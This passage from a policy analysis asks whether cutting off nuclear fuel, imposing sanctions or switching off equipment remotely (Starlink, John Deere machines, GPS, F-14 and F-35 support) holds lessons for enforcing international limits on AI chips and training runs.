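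India still tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and in July 2005 President Bush announced that he would work for full civil nuclear cooperation with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India regained American cooperation while keeping its nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan keeps giving in

Taiwan was far more dependent. In the 1970s it imported over 80% of its energy, and its economic plans relied on reactors that used American fuel. Miller quotes an account of a 1977 meeting where most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept Washington's demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and "the US controlled Taiwan's nuclear fuel supplies".

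Declassified cables in Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007) show that the United States had to ask Taiwan repeatedly to stop its reprocessing work. In September 1976, Taiwan promised to stop all work related to reprocessing. By January 1977, the State Department had learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was still in touch with a Dutch firm about the technology. An official, most likely an IAEA inspector, then found an exit from the research reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover.

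In March, the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan suspend the research reactor, hand over its plutonium and end any work that could produce weapons material. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in by April. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium, cancelled the Dutch deal and shut the reactor, telling most of the institute's staff that the closure was routine maintenance. Washington did not have to stop any fuel shipments to get these concessions.

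In 1978, American inspectors found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and Chiang had to promise again that Taiwan would not build a bomb. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Ten years later, the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family while on holiday. Burr treats this as evidence that the CIA had recruited agents at the institute. American officials then visited and found a new hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material such as spent fuel. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium in it. At Washington's insistence, Taiwan dismantled the hot cell and shut down the research reactor.

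By 1988 Taiwan had six power reactors and needed American fuel more than ever, yet its scientists had secretly resumed work on nuclear weapons. This dependence helped Washington win each confrontation, but it did not stop Taiwan from trying, and Washington could respond only after inspectors and an informant had exposed the work. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* credits the IAEA with a vital part in uncovering the work of the 1970s.

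### South Korea drops a reprocessing plant

South Korea wanted at least the ability to build a nuclear bomb after President Nixon began to reduce the American military presence in Asia. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water reactor from Canada. Its first American power reactor, Kori I, was not yet running. To finance the second, Kori II, it had asked the US Export-Import Bank for a loan of $132 million and $117 million in credits and guarantees, according to an American report in the National Security Archive.

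The Americans first used the loan to put pressure on South Korea. In 1975, Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff described a plan to warn Seoul that reprocessing could jeopardise it. In another memorandum, they wrote that if South Korea agreed to drop the reprocessing plant, Congress would be more likely to approve the loan and regulators would be more likely to license a fuel shipment for Kori I.

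Washington also lobbied the other suppliers. It had first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but Gheorghe reports that Seoul hoped to use this offer to play the suppliers off against each other. The Americans then pressed France until it agreed to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactor.

The United States and Canada still competed to sell reactors. In a January 1976 cable, also in the National Security Archive, an American diplomat told a Korean official that Canada would not act on US pressure because of this rivalry. But the diplomat understood why the Canadians worried about how their parliament would react if they signed and the American loan then fell through. A supplier finds it easier to withhold supply if it knows that its competitor is doing the same.

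Seoul postponed the reprocessing plant indefinitely and signed for the Canadian reactor on January 26, 1976, according to Yoon (2008) in The Korea Times. South Korean scientists later experimented with enrichment, however, and Gheorghe dates the end of Seoul's effort to 1981, under a new president.

### South Africa makes its own fuel

SAFARI-1, a research reactor near Pretoria, ran on American highly enriched uranium. *Into the Cold War*, a history of South Africa's uranium industry, notes that the country had to import this fuel despite its own rich uranium deposits. The United States sent 33 kilograms in all, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019).

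The United States stopped supplying fuel for the South African reactor in the mid-1970s. The Nuclear Museum says this happened in 1976 because South Africa refused to sign the NPT, while other accounts give the year as 1975. The operators ran the reactor for far fewer hours and cut its power from 20 megawatts to 5. The power cut alone would make the remaining fuel last four times as long.

South Africa was already building an enrichment plant, and rationing kept SAFARI-1 running until the country no longer needed its supplier. The plant began producing uranium good enough for the reactor in 1979, and the first domestically made fuel was ready in 1981. The plant also produced the uranium for South Africa's nuclear weapons.

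The Americans gave South Africa little reason to comply. Miller reports that its leaders did not expect the sanctions to end if they stopped the weapons programme, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the NPT as apartheid was ending. SAFARI-1 returned to full power in 1994, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015).

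### Fuel, loans and protection

| | India | Taiwan | South Korea | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on imported fuel | One power plant | High and rising | High in its plans | One research reactor |
| Fuel in hand | Enough to outlast the delays | First power reactor still awaiting a licence in 1977 | First power reactor not yet running | Some, which it rationed |
| Other suppliers | France, then China and Russia | Few without American consent | Canada and France, which joined the pressure | Its own plant from 1979 |
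| Cut-off | Carried out slowly | Threatened | Threatened, along with the loan | Carried out |
| Result | Kept its programme | Gave in, but tried again | Dropped the plant | Built bombs |

The threats worked in the two cases where they never had to be carried out, Taiwan and South Korea. This is partly expected, because a state that gives in avoids the penalty. But Taiwan and South Korea, unlike India and South Africa, also relied on the United States for their defence, so the table alone cannot show how much of the pressure came from fuel.

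The South Korean case is weak evidence about fuel in particular. One American plan in the National Security Archive expressly did not include breaking the fuel contracts for Kori I and II, ending all private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship. Gheorghe cites other cables in which Washington told Seoul that it would end all nuclear commerce. The documents may come from different stages of the dispute. Either way, the loan was easier to withhold because the United States had not yet promised it.

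Miller thinks that threats to abandon South Korea and Taiwan militarily and cut their aid played a key role, but that the threat of losing nuclear trade was also potent. What the officials said at the 1977 meeting supports that view in Taiwan's case. Burr puts more weight on America's position as Taiwan's "strategic protector", which let it send in inspection teams.

One event partly separates the effect of fuel supply from that of the security guarantee. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in January 1979 and let their defence treaty lapse a year later, but it kept supplying nuclear fuel. American inspectors visited without trouble that May, which suggests that the fuel supply still had some influence. But Taiwan resumed secret work during the 1980s, when it had a weaker security guarantee and more reactors, so fuel dependence alone was apparently not enough to prevent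 it.

An enforcer of AI commitments should therefore be careful about copying the successes. The United States might get a similar result from an ally that needs both its chips and its soldiers, but a rival that needs neither would be more like India, at best.

### Oil for a freeze in North Korea

The United States and North Korea made a different kind of bargain. By the early 1990s, North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and a plant to extract plutonium. The IAEA concluded in 1992 that North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

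Under the Agreed Framework of October 21, 1994, North Korea froze all these facilities and let IAEA inspectors confirm the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also reduce barriers to trade and move towards normal relations.

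The oil was meant to replace the electricity that North Korea gave up. The three frozen reactors would have had a capacity of about 255 megawatts, and 500,000 tonnes of oil can generate roughly 220 megawatts continuously. But Miller notes that satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to the reactors, so North Korea was probably giving up much less electricity than the oil was meant to replace, and its main concession was probably plutonium.

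The freeze lasted eight years and then collapsed within three months:

- In early October 2002, an American envoy in Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme.
- On November 14, the international consortium that delivered the oil suspended shipments from December.
- On December 12, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on December 31.
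- On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Officials in the Bush administration blamed North Korean cheating. The framework had frozen North Korea's plutonium programme, but the country had secretly started on the other route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, with technology from Pakistan. In the officials' view, continuing to send oil would have rewarded a violator.

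Miller puts more of the blame on the United States in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security. He accepts that the enrichment programme violated the spirit of the deal, but argues that the United States had by then repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. Construction of the first light-water reactor began only in 2002, a year before the project was due to be finished.

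A third explanation is that the suspension itself ended the freeze. In November 2002 the inspectors were still in Yongbyon and the plutonium programme was still frozen. The oil was the main benefit North Korea was actually receiving, and once it stopped, North Korea had little left to lose by restarting the reactor.

The enrichment programme began before the suspension, so the suspension can't have caused the cheating. The suspension probably did determine when the plutonium freeze ended, though North Korea may have wanted an excuse to end it. Nobody can say whether the freeze would have survived if the oil had kept coming while the two sides argued about enrichment.

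The suspension was also a weak penalty for a serious provocation. North Korea lost about 42,000 tonnes of oil a month, but China remained its main oil supplier. North Korea could respond by unfreezing its existing nuclear assets, including about 8,000 spent fuel rods with enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. It had accepted inspections in exchange for the oil, so stopping the shipments also ended outside monitoring of Yongbyon. An AI agreement that offered chips in exchange for inspections could fail in the same way. Suppliers would do better to withhold some benefits for minor breaches and keep providing enough to maintain access for as long as inspectors still learned something useful.

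### Taking fuel back and keeping some in reserve

In all these cases, buyers can build up material for bombs, and they fear that suppliers will cut them off unfairly. Suppliers have tried to solve both problems.

One answer to the first problem is for the supplier to take back the spent fuel, which contains the plutonium. Gheorghe describes an early attempt in December 1967, when the Soviet Union offered Romania a reactor if it would buy Soviet fuel and return it after use. Romania wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and bought heavy-water reactors from Canada instead.

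Russia made a similar arrangement with Iran for the reactor it completed at Bushehr. Under a February 2005 agreement, Russia would supply the fuel and Iran would return the spent fuel after it had cooled. Russia delivered the first load in the winter of 2007–2008, and the reactor started supplying electricity in 2011. Iran could not build up a permanent stock of plutonium at Bushehr as long as both sides kept to the agreement.

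The deal did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium elsewhere. Iranian officials said they could not rely on foreigners for fuel, and pointed to Eurodif, an enrichment company in France. Iran had invested in it in the 1970s but never received any enriched uranium. Russia's deliveries to Bushehr also ran late. Russia blamed missed payments, while some observers suspected it was pressuring Iran over enrichment. Iran may have wanted enrichment for other reasons, but these problems with suppliers gave it a good argument for enriching its own uranium.

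The equivalent for AI would be to lease chips and take them back. A supplier that leased chips for three years could refuse to renew a violator's lease, and the violator would lose the chips it already had as well as future supply. The violator would still have to return the chips, though, and a state that had just broken its training cap might refuse.

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan deals with the second problem, the buyer's mistrust. The IAEA owns a reserve there of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. It opened the storage site in 2017 and received the uranium in 2019. A country can buy from the reserve if it has lost its normal supply for exceptional reasons and cannot replace it on the market or from another government. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, with no unresolved question about its compliance. The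 head of the IAEA applies these rules, so no single supplier state can refuse a sale.

The bank would keep a compliant buyer supplied during a political dispute and give a violator nothing, as a supply assurance should. But the buyer would still need a company to make the uranium into fuel rods for its particular reactor, and only a dozen countries have such companies. The reserve is also too small to help several countries at once.

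A bank of AI chips would have the added problem that its chips would be out of date within a few years. The members of an agreement could instead reserve computing time in data centres in several countries and let an international body assign it to compliant states that had lost their supply. A state might then accept a threat to its supply more readily, because it would have another source of computing if others misused the threat. It would still have to trust the countries hosting the data centres.

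### Deterred states and competing suppliers

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from ever starting a weapons programme, so the cut-offs that governments carried out understate the leverage that fuel supply gives. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, states that depended on the United States have mostly been deterred. The states that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so the penalties failed.

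A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 states would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them with sanctions. Of these, 15 depend on American trade and protection, and the threat deters 12 of them. The other eight states start programmes, and sanctions stop one. The policy has then stopped 13 of the 20 states, or 65%, but counting only the cases where the United States imposed sanctions would give one success in eight, or 13%.

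Deterred states are hard to count because a government that never wanted a bomb looks the same as one that wanted a bomb but was deterred. Miller tries to separate the two with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries had started weapons programs before the threat became fully credible, which may be why they had programs to give up.

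In his 2017 article, Miller finds that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, although they had more of the necessary skills. One possible reason is that their power companies had a lot to lose from a weapons programme. After North Korea's test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even considering a Japanese bomb, because doing so could disrupt their plans for spent fuel. Cloud companies that rely on imported chips might likewise lobby their government to keep an AI commitment.

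Trade also made weapons programmes easier to see. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the programme in 15% of assessments when the country had a power reactor in operation or under construction, and in 52% when it had none. But they overestimated it in 48% of assessments when the country had such a reactor, and in 15% when it did not. Under the deterrence condition described earlier, supplying a country may therefore raise both the chance of catching it and the chance of punishing it for something it has not done.

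These findings have limits. Pursuit of nuclear weapons is rare, so Miller's statistical tests can easily miss an effect. He also describes Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea as easy cases for his argument, because all four were allied to or friendly with the United States. And the American government sometimes waived sanctions, as it did for India and Pakistan when it had more urgent reasons to work with them.

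Gheorghe focuses on the sellers and argues that when many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get better technology with fewer conditions. India did this in the 1950s and 1960s with Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union. The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, as they did with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two did between 1975 and 1990, and one did between 1991 and 2014, while another gave its weapons up.

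In the early 1990s, Romania could not get fresh fuel from the cartel for its two working research reactors, because it had earlier refused to let IAEA inspectors carry out its safeguards agreements. It turned to a purely civilian programme, partly because of the fuel shortage and partly because a revolution had overthrown Nicolae Ceaușescu, the leader who wanted the option of building nuclear weapons.

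Gheorghe expects cartels to weaken as power spreads among more states and their rivalry grows. That would threaten an AI agreement that relied on the United States and China to control supply together. But the two Cold War superpowers kept cooperating in the NSG even during their worst later disputes. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, accepts that the balance of power affects how easily states can get nuclear help from abroad, but thinks other causes explain the trend more simply. The NPT and other rules grew stronger over the same years, and suppliers may have learned which technologies were too dangerous to share. If Early is right, a suppliers' club for chips could outlast the political conditions that created it.

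Critics of supply-side control also doubt that it can hold against countries that enrich their own uranium. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest skills can build its own centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. Such a country needs no power reactor or foreign fuel, so suppliers have nothing to withhold. This objection is weaker for AI chips, which are much harder to make domestically than centrifuges, at least for now.

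### Fuel runs out and chips keep working

Chips differ from fuel in ways that sometimes help the enforcer. Tarapur's fuel had no direct connection to India's bomb, so cutting it off could punish India but not limit its bomb programme. A state that breaks a training cap needs AI chips to do it, so withholding them also reduces the size of its next forbidden run. Chips are also harder to stockpile than uranium, which keeps its value in storage.

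A violator whose supply is cut off could smuggle in AI chips more easily than reactor fuel. Reactor fuel is heavy and radioactive, and manufacturers make it to fit a particular type of reactor. Smugglers can hide AI chips in ordinary computer shipments and sell them to almost any data centre.

The largest difference between nuclear fuel and AI chips is that a reactor uses up its fuel. A light-water reactor with one spare load would stop producing power about three years after its last delivery. A stock of AI chips that loses 10% a year would still have 73% of its chips by then. The nuclear cases therefore probably overstate how much pressure an embargo on new chips could apply within a few years. India and South Africa held out even when they were denied fuel.

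Cutting off nuclear fuel is more like withholding operating licences than withholding new chips, because a chip uses up licences as a reactor uses up fuel. But a supplier whose chips need new licences every week would have more control than any nuclear fuel supplier ever had. Tarapur's operators had years to find a French replacement, and SAFARI-1's could ration the fuel they had. A state with a week's licences would have to give in, break the licence lock or retaliate long before it could find another supplier.

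## What sanctions and past remote shut-offs show

Economic sanctions provide a much larger sample than the four nuclear cases and the oil deal, which are too few to show how often a cut-off works. Since 1950, governments have restricted trade, finance, travel or arms sales more than 1,500 times, usually to make another government change its behaviour. Refusing to sell AI chips to a violator would be a sanction of this kind. Switching off equipment remotely is far rarer, and the known cases mostly involve satellite internet, farm machines and GPS.

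### One success in three, or one in twenty

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 sanctions cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several goals or phases, so the researchers rated 204 outcomes. They rated each outcome from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two ratings. A score of 9 or more counts as a success, so a complete victory (4) to which sanctions contributed only a little (2) scores 8 and counts as a failure.

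By this measure, 70 of the 204 outcomes were successes, or 34%.

| Goal of the sanctions | Outcomes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening a military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |

A success can be fairly slight. A score of 9 means sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sanctioning government only partly reached.

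Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the 40. Force or the threat of it had settled 18, eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions by Pape's definition, and three were unclear. Five successes in 115 cases is about 4%. Counting the three unclear cases as successes and removing the six that were not economic sanctions from the total would raise the rate to only 7%.

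Much of the gap arises because the two sides ask different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force. If a government gave in to an embargo while a hostile fleet waited off its coast, he would credit the fleet, while Hufbauer and colleagues could count the embargo as a success if it contributed enough. Pape's lower figure is so the better guide for an enforcer that can only withhold chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows action to disrupt an offending project, so the higher figure may fit it better. In the eight cases without a concession, the two sides instead disagree about what happened.

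Pape thinks sanctions usually fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's aims. Modern governments can also find substitutes for what they lose, and unpopular rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents.

These explanations matter less if the goal is to deny the target something. Pape separates sanctions from a "strategic embargo", which withholds critical goods to delay an adversary's military progress and does not require the adversary to change its mind. An embargo on AI chips could be both, but most of the cases in these counts provide little evidence about the delaying effect.

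### Threats that leave no sanction to count

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset also covers threats that nobody carried out. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The outcome is known for 1,024 of the 1,412. The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success and on whether cases with unknown outcomes count as failures.

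| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| Sender does better than target, in the coders' judgement | 454 | 32% | 44% |
| Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |

Under the widest definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanctions began, so a study of only imposed sanctions would miss them.

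Leaving out threats also distorts findings about what makes sanctions work. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of sanctions imposed through an international institution. If these hurt targets more than other sanctions do, a sensible target will give in as soon as the institution threatens them. The institution then imposes sanctions mainly on targets that were prepared to hold out, and a researcher who studied only those cases would conclude that institutions make little difference. Miller made a similar argument about nuclear sanctions.

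The TIES figures still can't be read as the chance that a chip embargo would work. Nearly half the cases are trade disputes, in which a government may want only a lower tariff. The researchers also found cases by searching newspapers and news digests, so they would probably miss warnings that stayed private, as many of Washington's warnings to Taiwan did at the time. The data also omit states that behaved well because they expected sanctions but were never threatened with them.

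A third source, the Global Sanctions Database, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that 455 of them aimed to defend human rights. About 40% of those ended in full or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, while the other 40% were still in force. Of the cases that had ended, about two-thirds therefore succeeded at least partly. The database relies on official statements, and a government that wants to drop an unpopular sanction has a reason to say it worked.

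### When sanctions work

In the sanctions cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, modest demands succeeded most often. An enforcer might consider a training cap modest because it asks a state to stop one training run, but a government that considers frontier AI vital to its security would see it as a major change of policy and resist accordingly.

Sanctions worked more often against friendly targets than hostile ones. They succeeded 46% of the time when relations had been cordial, 33% when neutral and 19% when antagonistic. Only nine sanctions against antagonists succeeded, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. For "other major policy changes", probably the closest category to an AI cap, sanctions succeeded 56% of the time against friends and never against antagonists. This matches the nuclear record, in which Taiwan and South Korea gave way to the country that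 protected them.

Bapat and colleagues did not find this pattern. They took 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success and ran a statistical model for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. If a factor matters only in some combinations, its apparent effect may depend on which other factors the researcher chose to include. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution helped reliably, whether the models covered threats, imposed sanctions or both. A formal alliance between the two sides made no consistent difference. The results may differ partly because Hufbauer and colleagues judged how warm relations were, and treaty allies can be on bad terms.

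Sanctions do not reliably work better when more countries impose them. In the TIES data, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, against 31% of unilateral ones, but Bapat and colleagues found no consistent benefit from extra countries once they allowed for other factors. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successes and failures had the same average level of international cooperation, although successes had more when the goal was ambitious. A coalition may have to weaken its sanctions to get every member to agree, and members may later stop cooperating. An institution can give members a common decision to follow and make it awkward to leave. For an AI agreement, a body with the authority to declare a breach may therefore help more than a few additional countries.

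The cost to the target is the best-supported factor in whether sanctions succeed. In Hufbauer and colleagues' cases, excluding Iraq, an extreme case, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income when they succeeded and 1.6% when they failed. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that threats of sanctions also work much better as the cost to the target rises.

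By that standard, a chip embargo looks small. The state in the earlier example buys $1.2 billion of chips a year. If its economy were worth $500 billion, that would be 0.24% of national income, far below the average for failed sanctions. The loss could be much greater than the price of the chips if hospitals, banks and factories came to depend on AI. For now, an embargo might have to include cloud services or other goods to hurt as much as the sanctions that worked. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 40% of the time when senders restricted exports, imports and finance together, and 25% of the time when they restricted only trade.

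Most targets in these studies were also much weaker than the countries sanctioning them. In the median case, the sanctioning country's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. The studies therefore offer little evidence about what happens when the United States or China tries to coerce the other.

Targets also adapt to sanctions if they have time. In 1935, after Italy invaded Ethiopia, members of the League of Nations restricted its access to credit and arms but kept selling it oil, which mattered most. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, writes that the Italian government promoted self-sufficiency and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings, while the coalition lost its resolve and gave up. Iacoviello thinks that the gradual sanctions on Russia between 2014 and 2022 similarly gave it time to prepare for harsher ones. Rented computing could be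 a gap in a chip embargo, as oil was in the sanctions on Italy.

Other buyers and sellers can make up much of the trade lost to a sanction. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India took close to 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing the full sanction at once. In their data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years, partly because governments are reluctant to lift a sanction that hasn't worked.

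### A trade ban inside a safety treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer model for an AI agreement than the many sanctions that punish a government for breaking a rule it never accepted. Its members promised to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990, members could not import these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export them to those countries. Another ban covered refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs imported from non-members.

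A non-member could avoid the treaty's trade restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so supply depended on compliance rather than membership. Taiwan could not join but followed the phase-out anyway, apparently in part because its exporters feared the trade ban. A similar exception could help an AI agreement that needs cooperation from Taiwan's chip fabs.

A ban on trade with outsiders becomes stronger as more countries join. Suppose staying outside costs a country 20 a year if all its trading partners are members, and proportionally less if only some are. Joining costs it 5 a year. It should then join once members account for more than a quarter of its trade, and its joining brings the next country closer to that point. A chip agreement might pass this threshold immediately for most countries, because so few states supply advanced chips. A country that made its own chips would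 need other reasons to join.

Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that its trade restrictions were essential to this because they removed the advantage of staying outside and making CFCs for everyone else. South Korea, which exported many refrigerators and cars, had good reason to worry about the restrictions and joined in 1992.

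But countries had other reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, the members created a fund to help developing countries pay to comply, with $160 million over three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Scientists had tied the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The threat of a trade ban and the offer of money arrived so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Because nearly everyone joined, the ban was hardly ever used against an important country. If the threat did persuade countries to join, it would have left little evidence, just as sanctions do when the threat alone is enough.

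The treaty's other members also had to respond when Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not end CFC production on time. They limited where it could export the chemicals and linked financial help to its progress. Russia objected to the limits but stopped production in 2000, after foreign governments had agreed to pay part of the cost. This is encouraging for cases where a member wants to comply but can't afford to. A state that breaks a training cap to get ahead of its rivals is a harder case, because it might expect to gain global dominance, which no country expected from making more CFCs.

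### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-known remote shut-offs involve Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Users connect through a dish called a terminal, and SpaceX can refuse service to a particular terminal or a whole area. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

In the most famous story of a remote shut-off, SpaceX had actually withheld a service from Ukraine rather than shut one off. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea while Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

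A second report, published by Reuters in July 2025, describes an actual shut-off. Musk reportedly ordered a cut in coverage around Kherson and some other areas in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals were reportedly disconnected, so soldiers lost contact with one another, drones stopped sending pictures and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong.

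There is no such dispute about the limits that SpaceX announced in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones because it had never intended the service as a weapon. Chavez notes that SpaceX needed no order from the US government to impose such limits. This is useful to an enforcer because a company can cut off a violator within minutes, but it also means the company can cut off an ally for its own reasons.

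In early 2026, SpaceX used the same power against Russia. Russian troops had obtained terminals through middlemen and begun mounting them on attack drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked the company for help. SpaceX first made terminals in Ukraine cut out above a certain speed, which affected drones more than soldiers on the ground. Within days, it moved to a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian users had to register, and any unlisted terminal in the country stopped working.

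SpaceX only needed to know which terminals were legitimate, so it could cut off the Russian ones without finding them. Operating licences would deal with smuggled chips in the same way. But SpaceX's approach also disconnected Ukrainian soldiers and civilians who had not registered in time.

Russian units switched to radio links, cables and other satellites, and some tried to get Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Ukrainian officials reported serious confusion on the Russian side, and Ukraine regained some ground in the south-east that month. The cut-off probably helped, but Ukraine had an interest in exaggerating its effect, and other events at the front may also have contributed.

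A Starlink terminal, like a hosted AI model, depends on the provider's own equipment. If SpaceX refuses to provide service, users cannot restore it by modifying the dish.

### Stolen farm machines

The theft of farm machines in Melitopol is a better test of a remote lock on equipment in hostile hands. Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city in early March 2022. CNN reported in May that they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer there and driven some of them more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya. The dealer's staff could track the machines because they transmitted their location. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

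CNN's account came from a Ukrainian businessman who knew the dealer, and it does not make clear who sent the command or exactly when. The lock applied to individual machines, so it apparently affected nobody else, but it did not bring the machines back. According to the same source, the thieves had found people in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and they could still sell the machines for parts.

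They may have succeeded, since tractor software was not hard to crack. Several years earlier, American farmers were buying cracked John Deere software from Ukraine so they could repair their own tractors. A lock on AI chips could be much stronger, though it would also face an attacker with more money.

### The GPS signal that the Pentagon made worse

GPS is the clearest case of a government deliberately degrading a service for years. The US Department of Defense added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons accurately. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, while American forces had special receivers that were much more accurate.

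The errors were meant to hinder the enemy, but they affected everyone with a civilian receiver, including American sailors, pilots and sometimes soldiers. The Pentagon did not have enough military receivers for the 1991 Gulf War, so troops used civilian ones and the government temporarily removed the errors.

Users also learned to correct the signal. A station at a precisely known location can measure the signal's error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, which reduces the error to a few metres. The US Coast Guard spent money on a network of such stations to remove errors that another part of the government was adding.

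President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, on the night of May 1, 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold almost at once. The government said it could now deny the signal in a particular region if it had to. Seven years later, it promised to build satellites without Selective Availability. A throttle on every AI chip in the world would probably be abandoned too, because so many honest users would want to get round it. A penalty aimed at one owner would give far fewer people a reason to try.

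### Withheld parts and updates

Iran's F-14 fighters show how long a complex machine can keep working without its maker's support. The United States delivered 79 of them before the 1979 revolution, then cut off spare parts after Iranian students took US diplomats hostage that November. Many observers expected the fleet to stop flying fairly soon.

Iran's F-14s fought throughout the Iran–Iraq war (1980–1988). Mechanics took parts from some aircraft to repair others, and Iran smuggled in components and learned to make some itself. Estimates of how many F-14s could fly at a given time in the 1980s range from around ten to several dozen. Iranian buyers also obtained parts from American military surplus, until the Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts in 2007 and began to shred its own retired jets. Some of Iran's F-14s were still in service four decades after the embargo began.

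The embargo clearly reduced the number of aircraft Iran could use, but it did not make Iran release the hostages quickly or change sides. A state with 100,000 AI chips could do what Iranian mechanics did and use parts from broken servers to repair others. Chips would be easier to maintain than aircraft because they have no moving parts, but harder to replace, since a state that can machine a new aircraft part usually can't make an advanced chip.

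Modern fighters depend far more on their maker. In 2025, after relations between Washington and Europe worsened, rumours spread that the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly, contained a secret kill switch. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, quotes a Wired article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose sources said no such switch exists. But the aircraft needs constant maintenance, software updates and fresh data for mapping and targeting. A former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that this chain was "essentially controlled by the United States".

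An F-35 cut off from this support would presumably still fly the next day. It would become less useful as its data aged and its spare parts ran out, though nobody outside the programme can say how quickly. The supplier therefore has leverage even without a kill switch, with the advantage that it can start with something small, such as a late update.

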